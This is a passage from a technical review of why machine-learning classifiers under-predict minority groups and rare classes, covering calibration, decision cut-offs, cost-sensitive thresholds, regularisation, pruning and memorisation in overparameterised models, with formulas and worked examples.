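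$$\text{gap}_a\le 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{\kappa\,P(a)}}$$

L(f) is the model's expected loss on new cases, L* is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the group, P(a) is the group's share of the population, and κ is a constant that depends on the type of loss. A model that predicts nearly as well as the ideal must be nearly calibrated in every large group. The limit on miscalibration is three times as high for a group with 10% of the population as for one with 90%, so the theorem gives small groups a weaker guarantee.

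Liu and colleagues also tested ERM on the Adult records and on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for various groups, even when the model did not use the group attribute. Several classifiers under-predict high incomes among women in the Adult data, but given these results, that shortfall in predicted labels need not come from poorly calibrated scores.

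### How overlap between classes removes rare predictions

How far can the labels fall short when the probabilities are perfect? Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, answer this exactly for two classes with Gaussian features. The features are independent within each class and have the same variances in both. Leino and colleagues write p* for the majority's share and define bias amplification B as the share of cases that the classifier assigns to the majority, minus p*. Their Proposition 1, with its terms regrouped, gives the most accurate possible classifier an amplification of

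$$B=(1-p^*)(1-h)-p^*q$$

where

$$h=\Phi\!\left(\beta+\frac{D}{2}\right),\qquad q=\Phi\!\left(\beta-\frac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures their separation in standard deviations. With a single feature, it is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The minority's recall is h, and q is the share of majority cases that the classifier wrongly assigns to the minority. The predicted minority share is therefore (1 − p*)h + p*q.

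For a minority of 25%, p* is 0.75 and the formula gives these results:

| Separation D | Predicted minority share | Underestimation score | Minority recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.1% | 0.96 | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 0.86 | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 0.44 | 27.5% | 77.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.05 | 2.6% | 75.1% |

The average predicted probability of belonging to the minority is 25% in every row. Only the labels change.

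The shortfall needs both imbalance and overlap between the classes. When the majority is three times as common, a case starts with odds of 3 to 1 against belonging to the minority, and its features must outweigh those odds before its minority probability passes 0.5. If the class means are D standard deviations apart, each standard deviation towards the minority mean multiplies the odds of belonging to the minority by e to the power D. The boundary therefore lies ln 3 / D, or 1.10/D, standard deviations beyond the midpoint between the means. When D is 3, the boundary is at 0.37, well short of the minority mean at 1.5. When D is 1, the boundary is at 1.10 and the minority mean is only at 0.5, so most minority cases are classified as majority. When the classes are equally common, ln 1 is zero, so the boundary sits at the midpoint and there is no shortfall at any separation.

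Real data follow the pattern roughly. Leino and colleagues applied naive Bayes with Gaussian features to four data sets that approximately met their assumptions. In one on drug consumption, the minority was 22% of cases and D was 0.86. The formula gives an amplification of about 0.16, and they measured 0.12, which means that the classifier predicted a minority share of about 10%. In a data set on diabetes, with a minority of 34% and a D of 1.15, the formula gives 0.09 and they measured 0.08. (They also found an avoidable kind of amplification, in which training overrates weak features, but it comes from too little data and not from the cut-off.)

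### Groups with less informative features

The formula also applies to each group separately. Suppose that 25% of applicants in both group A and group B are creditworthy (positive), but the bank has long credit histories for A and little credit history for B, so that D is 2 in A and 1 in B. The most accurate classifier labels 21.4% of A and 11.0% of B positive. B's rate is about half of A's, well below the 80% that the 80% rule requires. A creditworthy applicant has a 67% chance of approval in A and a 27% chance in B.

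Training did not cause this gap, since the probabilities are correct in both groups. Group size does not enter the formula, so the result would be the same if B were the larger group. In practice, though, a bank's questions may poorly capture the circumstances of a group that is rare in its records, and an observer could then easily mistake the effect of poor features for an effect of small numbers.

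Different base rates have a similar effect even when the features are equally good. If D is 2 in both groups but only 10% of B are positive, recall in B is 46% and the underestimation score is 0.62. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves more generally that if predictions are equally accurate for two groups, the one with the lower average outcome has lower recall, unless it is over-represented among the positive classifications.

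*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem "infra-marginality". When the distribution of risk differs between groups, a single cut-off usually gives them different error rates, and those differences reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions. Unequal recall is therefore weak evidence that training neglected a group. It still disadvantages the creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses, and the bank had some choice over which facts to record.

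### The cost of removing the shortfall

A developer could lower the cut-off in group B until the classifier labels 25% of its members positive. With D equal to 1, that takes a cut-off of about 0.35. The effects per 1,000 members of B are as follows:

| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 110 | 250 |
| True positives | 69 | 127 |
| False positives | 41 | 123 |
| Total errors | 223 | 246 |

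The lower cut-off adds 140 positive labels, of which 58 are right and 82 are wrong. The wrong labels must outnumber the right ones because every added case has a probability of being positive between 0.35 and 0.5. Leino and colleagues call this part of bias amplification unavoidable in the sense that any change to the most accurate classifier must make it less accurate.

Better features avoid the trade-off. If the bank obtained information that raised D in group B from 1 to 2, the share of positive labels would rise from 11.0% to 21.4% and accuracy from 77.7% to 87.3%. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* favours improving predictions in this way for the group that fares worse. Doing so requires new facts about each applicant, because adding records of more applicants with the same thin histories would not change D.

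### Cut-offs based on costs

Accuracy is the right aim only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best cut-off when they are not. If correct decisions cost nothing, a positive label has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and a negative label has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. The positive label is cheaper when p is above

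$$\tau=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a missed case and a false alarm count equally, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed case counts three times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. In a group with a base rate of 25% and a D of 1, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 raises recall from 27% to 69%. Errors per 1,000 cases rise from 223 to 309, but the total falls from 585 to 463 when each missed case counts as three errors.

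A cut-off of 0.25 does not restore the true share of positives. The classifier then labels 40% of that group positive, and 33% of a group with a D of 2, when 25% of each are positive. The group with poorer features now gets more positive labels than the other group, whereas it got fewer at a cut-off of 0.5. This happens because poor features leave more cases with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5, and lowering the cut-off makes those cases positive.

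Costs can also call for a higher cut-off. A well-known German credit data set comes with costs of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults and 1 for refusing one who would repay. If "will repay" is the positive label, the cut-off is 5/6, or about 0.83, and a bank using it would approve fewer people than at 0.5. Elkan criticises the cost table because it measures gains and losses from different baselines. A refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. Setting them to 0, with a gain of 1 for a repaid loan and a loss of 5 for a default, still gives a cut-off of 5/6.

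McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, isolated the effect of the cut-off by leaving the model unchanged. They used TabPFN-2.5, a network trained in advance on synthetic tables, which classifies new cases from a set of labelled examples without adjusting its parameters. Across 11 data sets, with minorities of 5% to 30% among the labelled examples, they moved the cut-off from 0.5 to the minority's share. Accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse rose from 0.446 to 0.729 on average, and from 0.372 to 0.752 on the Adult data set. Much of the apparent failure on rare classes therefore came from the cut-off, since the probabilities already contained usable information about them. Moving the cut-off cannot make up for information that the features lack. On one data set, numerai28.6, the average of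 the two classes' accuracies was 0.500 before the change and 0.504 after it.

McDowell and colleagues also report that imbalanced examples made the model's probabilities too favourable to the majority, but their test sets always contained equal numbers of each class. Elkan's theorem about changing base rates implies that a correct probability of 0.10 in a population with 10% positives becomes 0.50 in one with 50%. A model perfectly calibrated for the original population would therefore have looked biased on these tests. Their cut-off is also the correct one for a balanced test set, which makes the gain larger than it would be under a measure that favours overall accuracy in the original population.

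Lowering the cut-off is the right remedy when the probabilities are sound and a missed positive is worse than a false alarm. It leaves the probabilities intact, whereas *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that resampling damages calibration. If nobody can say how much worse one error is than the other, capacity can set the cut-off instead. Fraiman and Fraiman consider a clinic that can follow up only a fixed number of patients, and label the highest-scoring patients positive until the places run out. If the number of places equals the expected number of true cases, the underestimation score is 1 by construction. Training can still matter when the cut-off is well chosen, because they also found that a support vector machine detected more rare cases when the limit was built into its training than when the cut-off was moved afterwards.

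Separate cut-offs for each group need a further justification. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) treats a single cut-off, applied to everyone's true probability, as the ideal. With cut-offs of 0.5 in A and 0.35 in B, the bank would approve a member of B with a probability of 0.40 and refuse a member of A with 0.45. Elkan's formula gives a reason to do that only if the costs of errors differ between the groups, for example because people in B have no other lender to turn to. An institution may also decide to accept some extra errors to achieve equal recall.

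Group-specific cut-offs can also compensate for wrong probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes usually ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he suggests finding the cut-off by experiment. The same approach can work for a group whose scores are all too low, although recalibrating the scores corrects the error more directly.

### When the probabilities themselves are too low

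The cut-off account assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, and the main objection to it is that they often aren't. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argue that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars. They reason that the lowest value among five observed positives is almost always higher than the lowest among all positives in the population, while thousands of negatives show clearly how far the common class extends. A boundary drawn between the two classes therefore tends to sit too far toward the rare class.

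For a model with one feature whose coefficient is fixed at 1, they derive an approximate bias in the intercept:

$$E(\hat\beta_0-\beta_0)\approx\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

Here π̄ is the average probability of an event and n is the number of cases. The bias is negative whenever events make up less than half of the data. For rare events it is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events, so the count of events matters far more than their share. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem, but not 2,000 among 100,000.

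Phelps and colleagues use King and Zeng's own formula to argue that the bias is too small to explain neglect of the minority class. With 500 cases and 2% events, the bias is −0.049 on the log-odds scale, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.488. A probability of 2% would become about 1.9%, a relative error of 5%. That could matter to someone estimating the risk of war, but it would rarely change the predicted label.

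King and Zeng report larger effects in simulations. With 500 cases, 2.8% of them events, their preferred estimate differed from ordinary logistic regression by up to about 3 percentage points. With 20,000 cases, 0.15% of them events, the maximum difference was still 1.8 points. These figures compare the two methods at the feature value where they disagree most, so they do not measure how far ordinary logistic regression falls below the truth. The preferred estimate also allows for uncertainty about the coefficients, which raises small probabilities further. In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, this method overestimated the observed event rate by as much as 38.8% and had the largest errors in almost all settings.

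The first-order condition also limits the objection, because it makes ordinary logistic regression match the observed event rate on average. King and Zeng acknowledge this and say that the feature's coefficient typically errs in the opposite direction to offset the low intercept. Puhr and colleagues correspondingly found that, with few events, ordinary logistic regression gave probabilities that were too low for low-risk cases and too high for high-risk ones. When events are rare, cases near a cut-off of 0.5 are among those with the highest predicted risk, so this error would tend to add positive labels. King and Zeng's bias is real, but it poorly explains missing positive labels in the models for which they derived it.

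When a model's probabilities are too low for a group, the shortfall begins before anyone chooses a cut-off. Suppose 10% of 9,000 applicants in A are positive and 30% of 1,000 in B, and the model has neither a group indicator nor any feature related to the group. The average predicted probability is then 12% in both groups. This matches the overall base rate, as the first-order condition requires, but is 18 points too low in B. Liu and colleagues say their guarantee fails in this case, and also when a model is too restricted to approximate the true probabilities. A group indicator would correct the average in B, but it shifts every member's log-odds by the same amount, so individual probabilities would still be wrong if, say, income predicts repayment differently in B. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that moving the cut-off is the best solution in large samples when the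 model can represent the true probabilities, but not when it can't.

The guarantee is also weaker for flexible models with many features. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that the max-margin classifier, which separates the training classes by the widest possible gap, becomes less well calibrated as the minority becomes rarer. Phelps and colleagues prove that decision trees grown until every leaf contains only one class can instead over-predict the minority. In simulations reported in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), the average predicted probability exceeded the true one by up to 23%.

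A developer can separate the two explanations by comparing a group's average predicted probability with its base rate on new cases. Suppose a model trained on Adult labels only 6% of women positive, when the base rate is about 11%. An average prediction near 11% would suggest that the cut-off is the cause, while an average near 6% would suggest the model or its training. The comparison cannot show whether a different cut-off would help. Elkan notes that C4.5, a common tree-building program, often prunes a tree to a single leaf when one class is rare. If that leaf outputs the base rate, the average is exactly right, but every cut-off labels either everyone positive or nobody. The leaves of a fully grown tree output only 0 or 1, so every cut-off between those values produces the same labels.

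## The view that the model is too simple to fit the minority

A decision tree pruned to a single leaf treats every case alike, so it cannot pick out a minority. Cunningham and Delany argue that less severe limits on a model's capacity can also cause under-prediction, because the model misses the weak pattern in a small group's few positives.

Developers often limit a model's capacity on purpose to guard against overfitting. This is called regularisation, and examples include capping the number of leaves in a tree or penalising large weights in a neural network. If Cunningham and Delany are right, it mainly harms minorities.

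### How a penalty shrinks a group's correction

Suppose a model has already learned the majority's pattern and has one extra parameter, b, which it adds to its predictions for members of group B. For each of the group's n training examples, r is the label minus the prediction from the majority's pattern. Sampling noise aside, the average of r is the group's true offset, Δ. With squared loss and a penalty λ on the square of b, training minimises

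$$\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-b)^2+\lambda b^2$$

The slope is zero when nΔ − nb = λb, which gives

$$\hat b=\frac{n\Delta}{n+\lambda}$$

With λ = 100, the fitted offset is 0.91Δ for a group with 1,000 examples and 0.33Δ for a group with 50. The model has the same capacity in both cases because it has one parameter for the group, but the smaller group has fewer examples to counteract the penalty.

Many programs divide the loss by the total number of examples, N, and leave the penalty undivided. The fitted offset then depends only on the group's share of the data, n/N. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not reduce the shrinkage unless the developer also lowered the penalty.

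As with the penalised group indicator in logistic regression, shrinkage lowers the group's predictions only if its true rate, given its features, is higher than the majority's pattern predicts. Suppose that pattern gives some applicants a 20% chance of being positive, but the true rate for such applicants in B is 30%. A model with 50 examples from B and λ = 100 then predicts 23.3%. If the true rate in B is instead 10%, the same model predicts 16.7%, which is too high. Women in the Adult records had high incomes less often than men, so a penalty on the correction for sex would raise the predictions for women unless the other features account for more than the whole gap.

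*Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) found this kind of shrinkage in simulations with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients. The lasso estimate was too close to zero, and the error shrank as the minority's share grew. Removing the penalty left some error, because part of the model was estimated from the majority's data and carried over the errors in that estimate. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) gives a more general condition for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients. Underfitting is likely when the directions that matter most are those the penalty shrinks most. Ridge shrinks most where the data vary least, and an indicator for a very small group varies little.

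### Experiments with smaller trees and heavier penalties

Cunningham and Delany first tested their account on the Adult records, using gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, which adds trees one after another. They compared a model of 5 trees with one of 50. The two were almost equally accurate, at 85% and 86%. Both predicted too few high incomes, and the shortfall was larger for women. It was largest for women in the 5-tree model, which predicted a high income for 6% of them, giving a score of about 0.55.

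The small model may not have overlooked a pattern specific to women. Gradient boosting usually starts every case at the overall base rate, here 24%, and each tree then adjusts the probabilities slightly. Suppose every tree selects the same group of people, 80% of whom have high incomes. With a typical step size of 0.1, their probability is still only 0.48 after five trees, so the model labels all of them negative. A sixth tree raises it above 0.5. The average probability for women would probably still be above 11% at that point, because it started at 24%. Underfitting here keeps probabilities close to the base rate, so if the base rate is below 0.5, fewer cases pass the cut-off for a positive label.

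The second test used records of 7,214 defendants, with reoffending as the positive outcome. About 46% of all defendants reoffended, and 38% of the white defendants, who were a minority in these data. A decision tree with 30 leaves was more accurate on new cases than one with 1,349 leaves, but it under-predicted reoffending more, especially among white defendants. (Here, under-prediction works in the group's favour.)

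The large tree's better score is weak evidence that it had learned more about the group. If each leaf contains a single training case, the tree copies that case's label to any new case that reaches the leaf. It then labels roughly the right share positive even if the features are useless. O'Neill and Costello made a related calculation in 2023. They assumed that positives are scattered at random across leaves of a given size, and worked out how often more than half of a leaf's cases would be positive. At the base rates for men and women in Adult, their formula gives these shares of positive labels:

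| Cases per leaf | Base rate 30% | Base rate 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 0.05% |

Real features carry information, so real trees lose far fewer positives than this. Still, merging cases into larger leaves makes the group with the lower base rate lose a larger share of its positives, even if the two groups are the same size. When the base rate is above 50%, the effect reverses and larger leaves produce too many positive labels.

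Cunningham and Delany also added an artificial group marker to two small data sets, one on 440 wholesale customers and one on the knowledge of 403 users. The marker applied to 30% of the negatives and to either 30% or 15% of the positives. They then increased the penalty on a neural network's weights. When the marker was equally common in both classes, heavy penalties lowered the marked group's score and the overall score by about the same amount. When the marker applied to only 15% of the positives, the marked group's score fell further.

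The marked group was a minority in both versions, so its size alone did not produce the extra shortfall. The second version changed the group's base rate to about 19% in the wholesale data, compared with 36% for everyone else. Shrinking the group's own correction cannot explain the result either, because the marker made a positive label less likely, and shrinking its effect would have raised the group's predictions. More plausibly, the penalty shrank all the weights, which left fewer cases above the cut-off, and a group with a low base rate had few cases above it to begin with.

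With scikit-learn's default settings, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network under-predicted the minority class in these data, but three tree-based classifiers did not. Cunningham and Delany warn against concluding that trees are immune, since limiting their size could make them under-predict too. They add that tuning would improve the other four classifiers.

### Noise and regularisation in simulated admissions

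Blanzeisky and Cunningham turned the account into separate hypotheses and tested them on 5,000 synthetic university applicants, half from a favoured group and half from a disadvantaged one. Each applicant had an IQ score between 80 and 120 and a score on the SAT, an American admissions test, that depended on both IQ and group. Admission depended partly on chance and partly on the SAT score, so the favoured group had a higher admission rate. Blanzeisky and Cunningham trained seven classifiers on 70% of the applicants, tested them on the rest, repeated each experiment twenty times and took the median underestimation score.

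In the first experiment, they added random noise to the numerical features, and the underestimation score fell as the noise increased. They reason that noisy data force a developer to use a simpler model, because a complex one would fit the noise, and that the simpler model then under-predicts the minority.

However, noise would lower the score even without any simplification, because it makes the classes overlap more. Greater overlap lowers the score of even the most accurate classifier, according to the formula from Leino and colleagues. For a minority of 25% and a separation of two standard deviations, noise that doubles the variance of the feature cuts the separation to 1.41 and the score from 0.86 to 0.68. The noise experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that is too simple from one that correctly reflects poor features.

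The second experiment is a more direct test of capacity. It used the four classifiers with an explicit control on regularisation: decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression. Stronger regularisation lowered the score. Blanzeisky and Cunningham explain this by saying that a restricted model concentrates on the majority when examples from the minority are very scarce, but the two groups in their data were the same size. The result fits a simpler explanation better, namely that regularisation removes positive labels generally and has the largest effect where the base rate is low. (They varied the size of the group and the class separately, in an experiment on imbalance.)

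One of their negative results also counts against the view that the model is too simple. When they chose each model's settings with the underestimation score in mind, the score improved by only 2% in preliminary tests. If excess regularisation were the main cause, choosing a better amount of it should have helped more.

### Amplification at both ends of the capacity range

Hall and colleagues varied capacity in image classifiers and found that too much capacity can also be harmful. They randomly split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into a positive half and a negative half. They then created two groups by inverting the colours of a share 0.5 − ε of the positive images and 0.5 + ε of the negative images. At ε = 0.3, both groups and both classes are equally large, but inverted positives make up only 10% of the data, and only 20% of inverted images are positive.

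Their main model was a residual network, a standard type of image classifier, with 110 layers. They varied its depth from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels, and its weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². In all three experiments, bias amplification was high for models with little capacity, fell to a minimum as capacity increased, then rose again.

Hall and colleagues suggest a different reason for each side of the V. A weak network cannot recognise the objects well, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to detect and partly predicts the label. A strong network can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident, which lowers its training loss.

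Amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, while test accuracy was highest at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who tuned this network for accuracy would therefore have regularised it too little to minimise amplification. Greater depth and width kept improving accuracy throughout the range tested, even where they increased amplification.

The left side of the V supports the simplicity account, but the mechanism differs from the one in the shrinkage formula. A penalty on a group's correction makes the model use group membership too little, whereas Hall and colleagues' weak networks used it too much because it was easier to recognise than the class. Hall and colleagues checked this by swapping the roles, so that the networks predicted inversion and the objects defined the groups. Early in training, when the original networks had amplified the bias most, the new ones reduced it. They also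 blended pairs of images, one showing the class and one the group. As the group image became more visible than the class image, amplification became positive and kept growing.

The amount of training data had a similarly uneven effect. As the training set grew from 10% to 100% of the images, amplification rose and then fell. Hall and colleagues attribute the low amplification in very small training sets to overfitting; a network that has not learned the link between group and label cannot amplify it.

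### Pruned networks

Pruning, another way to reduce capacity, removes most of a network's weights, usually the smallest, so that the network can run on cheaper hardware. Blanzeisky and Cunningham cite research on pruning by Hooker and colleagues as evidence that regularisation causes underestimation, but the detailed results of that research do not fit this reading well.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it raised the false positive rate among men by 49.5% of its original value, compared with 6.3% among women. Hooker and colleagues link this to the scarcity of blond men and conclude that pruning sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve overall performance.

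False positives raise the underestimation score, though. Blond people were about 2% of the men and 24% of the women in the data. Combining those base rates with the error rates gives approximate scores:

| | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 37.4% | 32.1% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| False positive rate | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
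| Underestimation score | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Pruning made the network worse at finding blond men, but the pruned network labelled more men blond overall. The extra false positives made up for the missed cases, so the network no longer under-predicted blond hair among men. Recall fell by more percentage points for women than for men, and the women's score also fell. The experiment is good evidence that reducing capacity increases errors in a rare subgroup, but not that it causes under-prediction there.

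Pruning may harm some classes more than others even when none of them is rare. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, used image sets with equal numbers of examples in every class and removed between half and 98% of the parameters. Heavy pruning widened the relative gap between classes with below-average recall and the rest, while moderate pruning narrowed it. The effect of heavy pruning was stronger on harder tasks and in less complex networks, which suggests that lost capacity harms difficult classes whether or not they are rare. Rare classes are often difficult too, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are easy to confuse.

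### One model for both groups or one for each

A model can also be too simple in the sense that it has to use one pattern for two groups that differ. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analysed this case by comparing a single ridge regression for both groups with a separate one for each. They write R with the subscript s for a model's expected squared error on group s, measured against that group's true pattern, and define

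$$\mathrm{ODD}=|R_2(\hat f)-R_1(\hat f)|,\qquad \mathrm{EDD}=|R_2(\hat f_2)-R_1(\hat f_1)|,\qquad \mathrm{ADD}=\frac{\mathrm{ODD}}{\mathrm{EDD}}$$

ODD is the gap in error between the groups when they share a model, and EDD is the gap when each group has its own. An ADD above 1 means sharing a model widened the gap.

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for these errors in the limit where the number of features d and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio. The formulas separate errors that come from the penalty and from differences between the groups' patterns from errors caused by noise in the labels. In the simplest case, a group with n examples has its own model, with no penalty and fewer features than examples. Its error is then

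$$R_s(\hat f_s)=\frac{\sigma_s^2\,\phi_s}{1-\phi_s},\qquad \phi_s=\frac{d}{n_s}$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 50 features, a group of 1,000 has an error of 0.053σ² and a group of 100 has an error of σ², about 19 times as large. Capacity plays no part in this gap, because both models can represent the true pattern exactly. The smaller group simply has too few examples to estimate 50 coefficients well.

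To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues trained on random combinations of the features, whose number stands in for the size of a neural network. They used two groups of equal size with different true patterns. When the model had more parameters than examples, ADD was generally above 1 and rose as the regularisation penalty became weaker. ADD was generally below 1 with fewer parameters than examples, and close to 1 at every model size under a heavy penalty. These results conflict with the simplicity account, since sharing a model widened the gap mainly when the model was large and lightly regularised.

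A ratio near 1 is less reassuring under a heavy penalty, because a strong enough penalty drives all the coefficients to zero, and the shared and separate models then make the same useless predictions and have the same gap. The theory also concerns squared error in regression and does not directly address the share of positive labels. A larger squared error could come just as easily from predictions that are too high as from ones that are too low.

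Sharing a model can also help the group with poorer data. In a test on handwritten digits coloured red or green, Subramonian and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The gap in error between the colours was much larger with separate networks than with a shared one, because the shared network could apply what it learned from the cleaner red digits to the green ones. Fitting a common pattern to the groups does harm only to the extent that they really differ.

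### Too little capacity or too little data

The experiments with fewer trees, heavier penalties and pruned weights kept the data fixed, so their effects do come from reduced capacity. But developers usually reduce capacity because data are scarce, and this makes the two causes hard to separate in practice. The example of a group with a true rate of 30%, where the majority's pattern gives 20%, shows why. With 50 examples from the group, the predictions are as follows (the typical error is the root mean square error):

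| Penalty λ | Average prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 6.5 points |
| 21 | 27.0% | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 23.3% | 7.0 points |

A penalty of 21 gives the smallest typical error for this group, but it makes the group's predictions 3 points too low on average. A developer who cared only about accuracy within the group would still choose it, because an offset estimated from 50 people is so noisy. With 1,000 examples from the group, the same penalty would lower the average prediction by only 0.2 points. The penalty directly causes the shortfall, but it is needed because there is so little data on the group.

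O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, show how often such shortages occur in the Adult data set. After grouping the values of each feature into broad categories, they found 1,376 distinct combinations of features among 45,222 records, most of them shared by fewer than 10 people. Of the non-white people, 37% had a combination shared by at most 25 people, compared with 9% of the white people. O'Neill and Costello argue that regularisation merges these small combinations into larger ones and so overwrites what is distinctive about minorities. Their figures show that minorities are more exposed to such merging, but not whether it leads to under-prediction or over-prediction. They also did not test the effect of changing the level of regularisation, since each standard model in their comparison used a single tuned level.

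In 2023, O'Neill and Costello proposed that small samples alone can cause under-prediction. Their argument uses the rule of succession, which estimates a probability as (K + 1)/(N + 2) after K positives in N cases. If all 16 relevant members of the majority are positive, the estimate is 0.94, and if all 4 relevant members of the minority are, it is 0.83. But both estimates are far above 0.5, so a classifier would label both sets of people positive. The rule also raises observed proportions that are below 0.5, whereas under-prediction would require lowering them.

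Their own data suggest that base rates are a better explanation. They measured a decision tree's under-prediction in more than 70 subsets of Adult and of a data set on reoffending. Among the smaller groups in Adult, the correlation between base rate and under-prediction was 0.49. Adding a measure of how many small feature combinations a group contained raised it only to 0.56. In the reoffending data, the correlation was 0.86 with or without that measure.

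Some recent evidence isolates the effect of too little capacity. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small networks to decide whether the sum of a sequence of numbers is odd or even, using data in which a simpler shortcut often gave the right answer. As the data became more imbalanced, two-layer networks became better at learning the real rule, while one-layer networks did not, so in this task a network needed enough capacity to learn from the rare examples. More regularisation also made success less stable. With a weight decay of 0.4 and an imbalance setting of 0.9, 21 of 30 two-layer networks reached the success threshold, but 15 of those later fell back to roughly the shortcut's performance.

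On natural images, however, some regularisation usually helps the minority. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest accuracy on their worst group, about 5% below the best setting. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022), which studied data with a few common classes and many rare ones, tuning the weight decay raised the accuracy of one existing method from 42.0% to 51.3%. Larger data sets needed less weight decay, as one would expect if weight decay mainly makes up for missing data.

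## The view that flexible models memorise the minority instead of learning it

Weight decay helped the worst group on CelebA, so too little capacity cannot be the only problem. A model with plenty of capacity can also fail, by fitting each rare training case individually. The XGBoost model that Bachoc and colleagues trained on the Adult records showed this symptom, recognising a far higher share of the high-income women in its training data than in the test set.

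On the memorisation view, this kind of gap is typical of overparameterised models, which are flexible enough to fit every training example exactly. Such a model reaches zero training error on the minority even if it has learned nothing that applies to new cases, because it can fit a few examples by their individual quirks. Hall and colleagues' finding that bias amplification rises again in large networks is consistent with this view.

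### Core and spurious features

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of feature that a model can learn from. Core features reflect the label itself, such as the shape of a bird. Spurious features reflect an attribute that usually goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the background of the photograph.

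Their Waterbirds data set illustrates the difference with cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Label and background define four cells, two majority cells where the background matches the bird and two minority cells where it does not. A model that uses only the background does very well on average but fails on both minority cells. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate in any cell.

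A model that relies on the background makes opposite errors in the two minority cells. If "waterbird" is the positive label, the model misses waterbirds on land and wrongly labels landbirds on water as positive. It under-predicts the label on land, where waterbirds were rare in training, and over-predicts it on water, where they were common. In CelebA, the spurious attribute is sex and the smallest cell is blond men. Every error on a blond man is a missed positive, so that cell's error rate is 100% minus recall.

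### Larger models with worse results on the minority

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a 10-layer residual network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained network, converted the output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They trained each model twice, once with plain ERM and once with a reweighted loss in which all four cells counted equally.

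| | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | over 50% | over 50% |
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | about 44% | about 44% |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

With the reweighted loss, the best small network for CelebA still misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst cell. Wider networks removed those training errors and had a lower average error on new cases, but they did worse on new cases from the smallest cell. A developer who compared only average errors would have chosen a large model.

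Plain ERM failed on blond men at every width in the table, including widths at which the network could not fit all its training data, so the failure does not require memorisation. The experiment shows that a small model can learn the minority if the loss gives that group enough weight, and that this extra weight stops helping when the model can memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried removing majority examples until all four cells were the same size, which left 3.4% of the training data for CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network, and the two had nearly the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%). So large networks can learn to recognise blond men, but something about the full data set leads training to a different solution.

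### Why it is cheaper to memorise the minority

On this view, many overparameterised models fit the training set perfectly, and the training algorithm selects one that needs to memorise few examples. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example had 100 noisy core features and 100 much less noisy spurious features.

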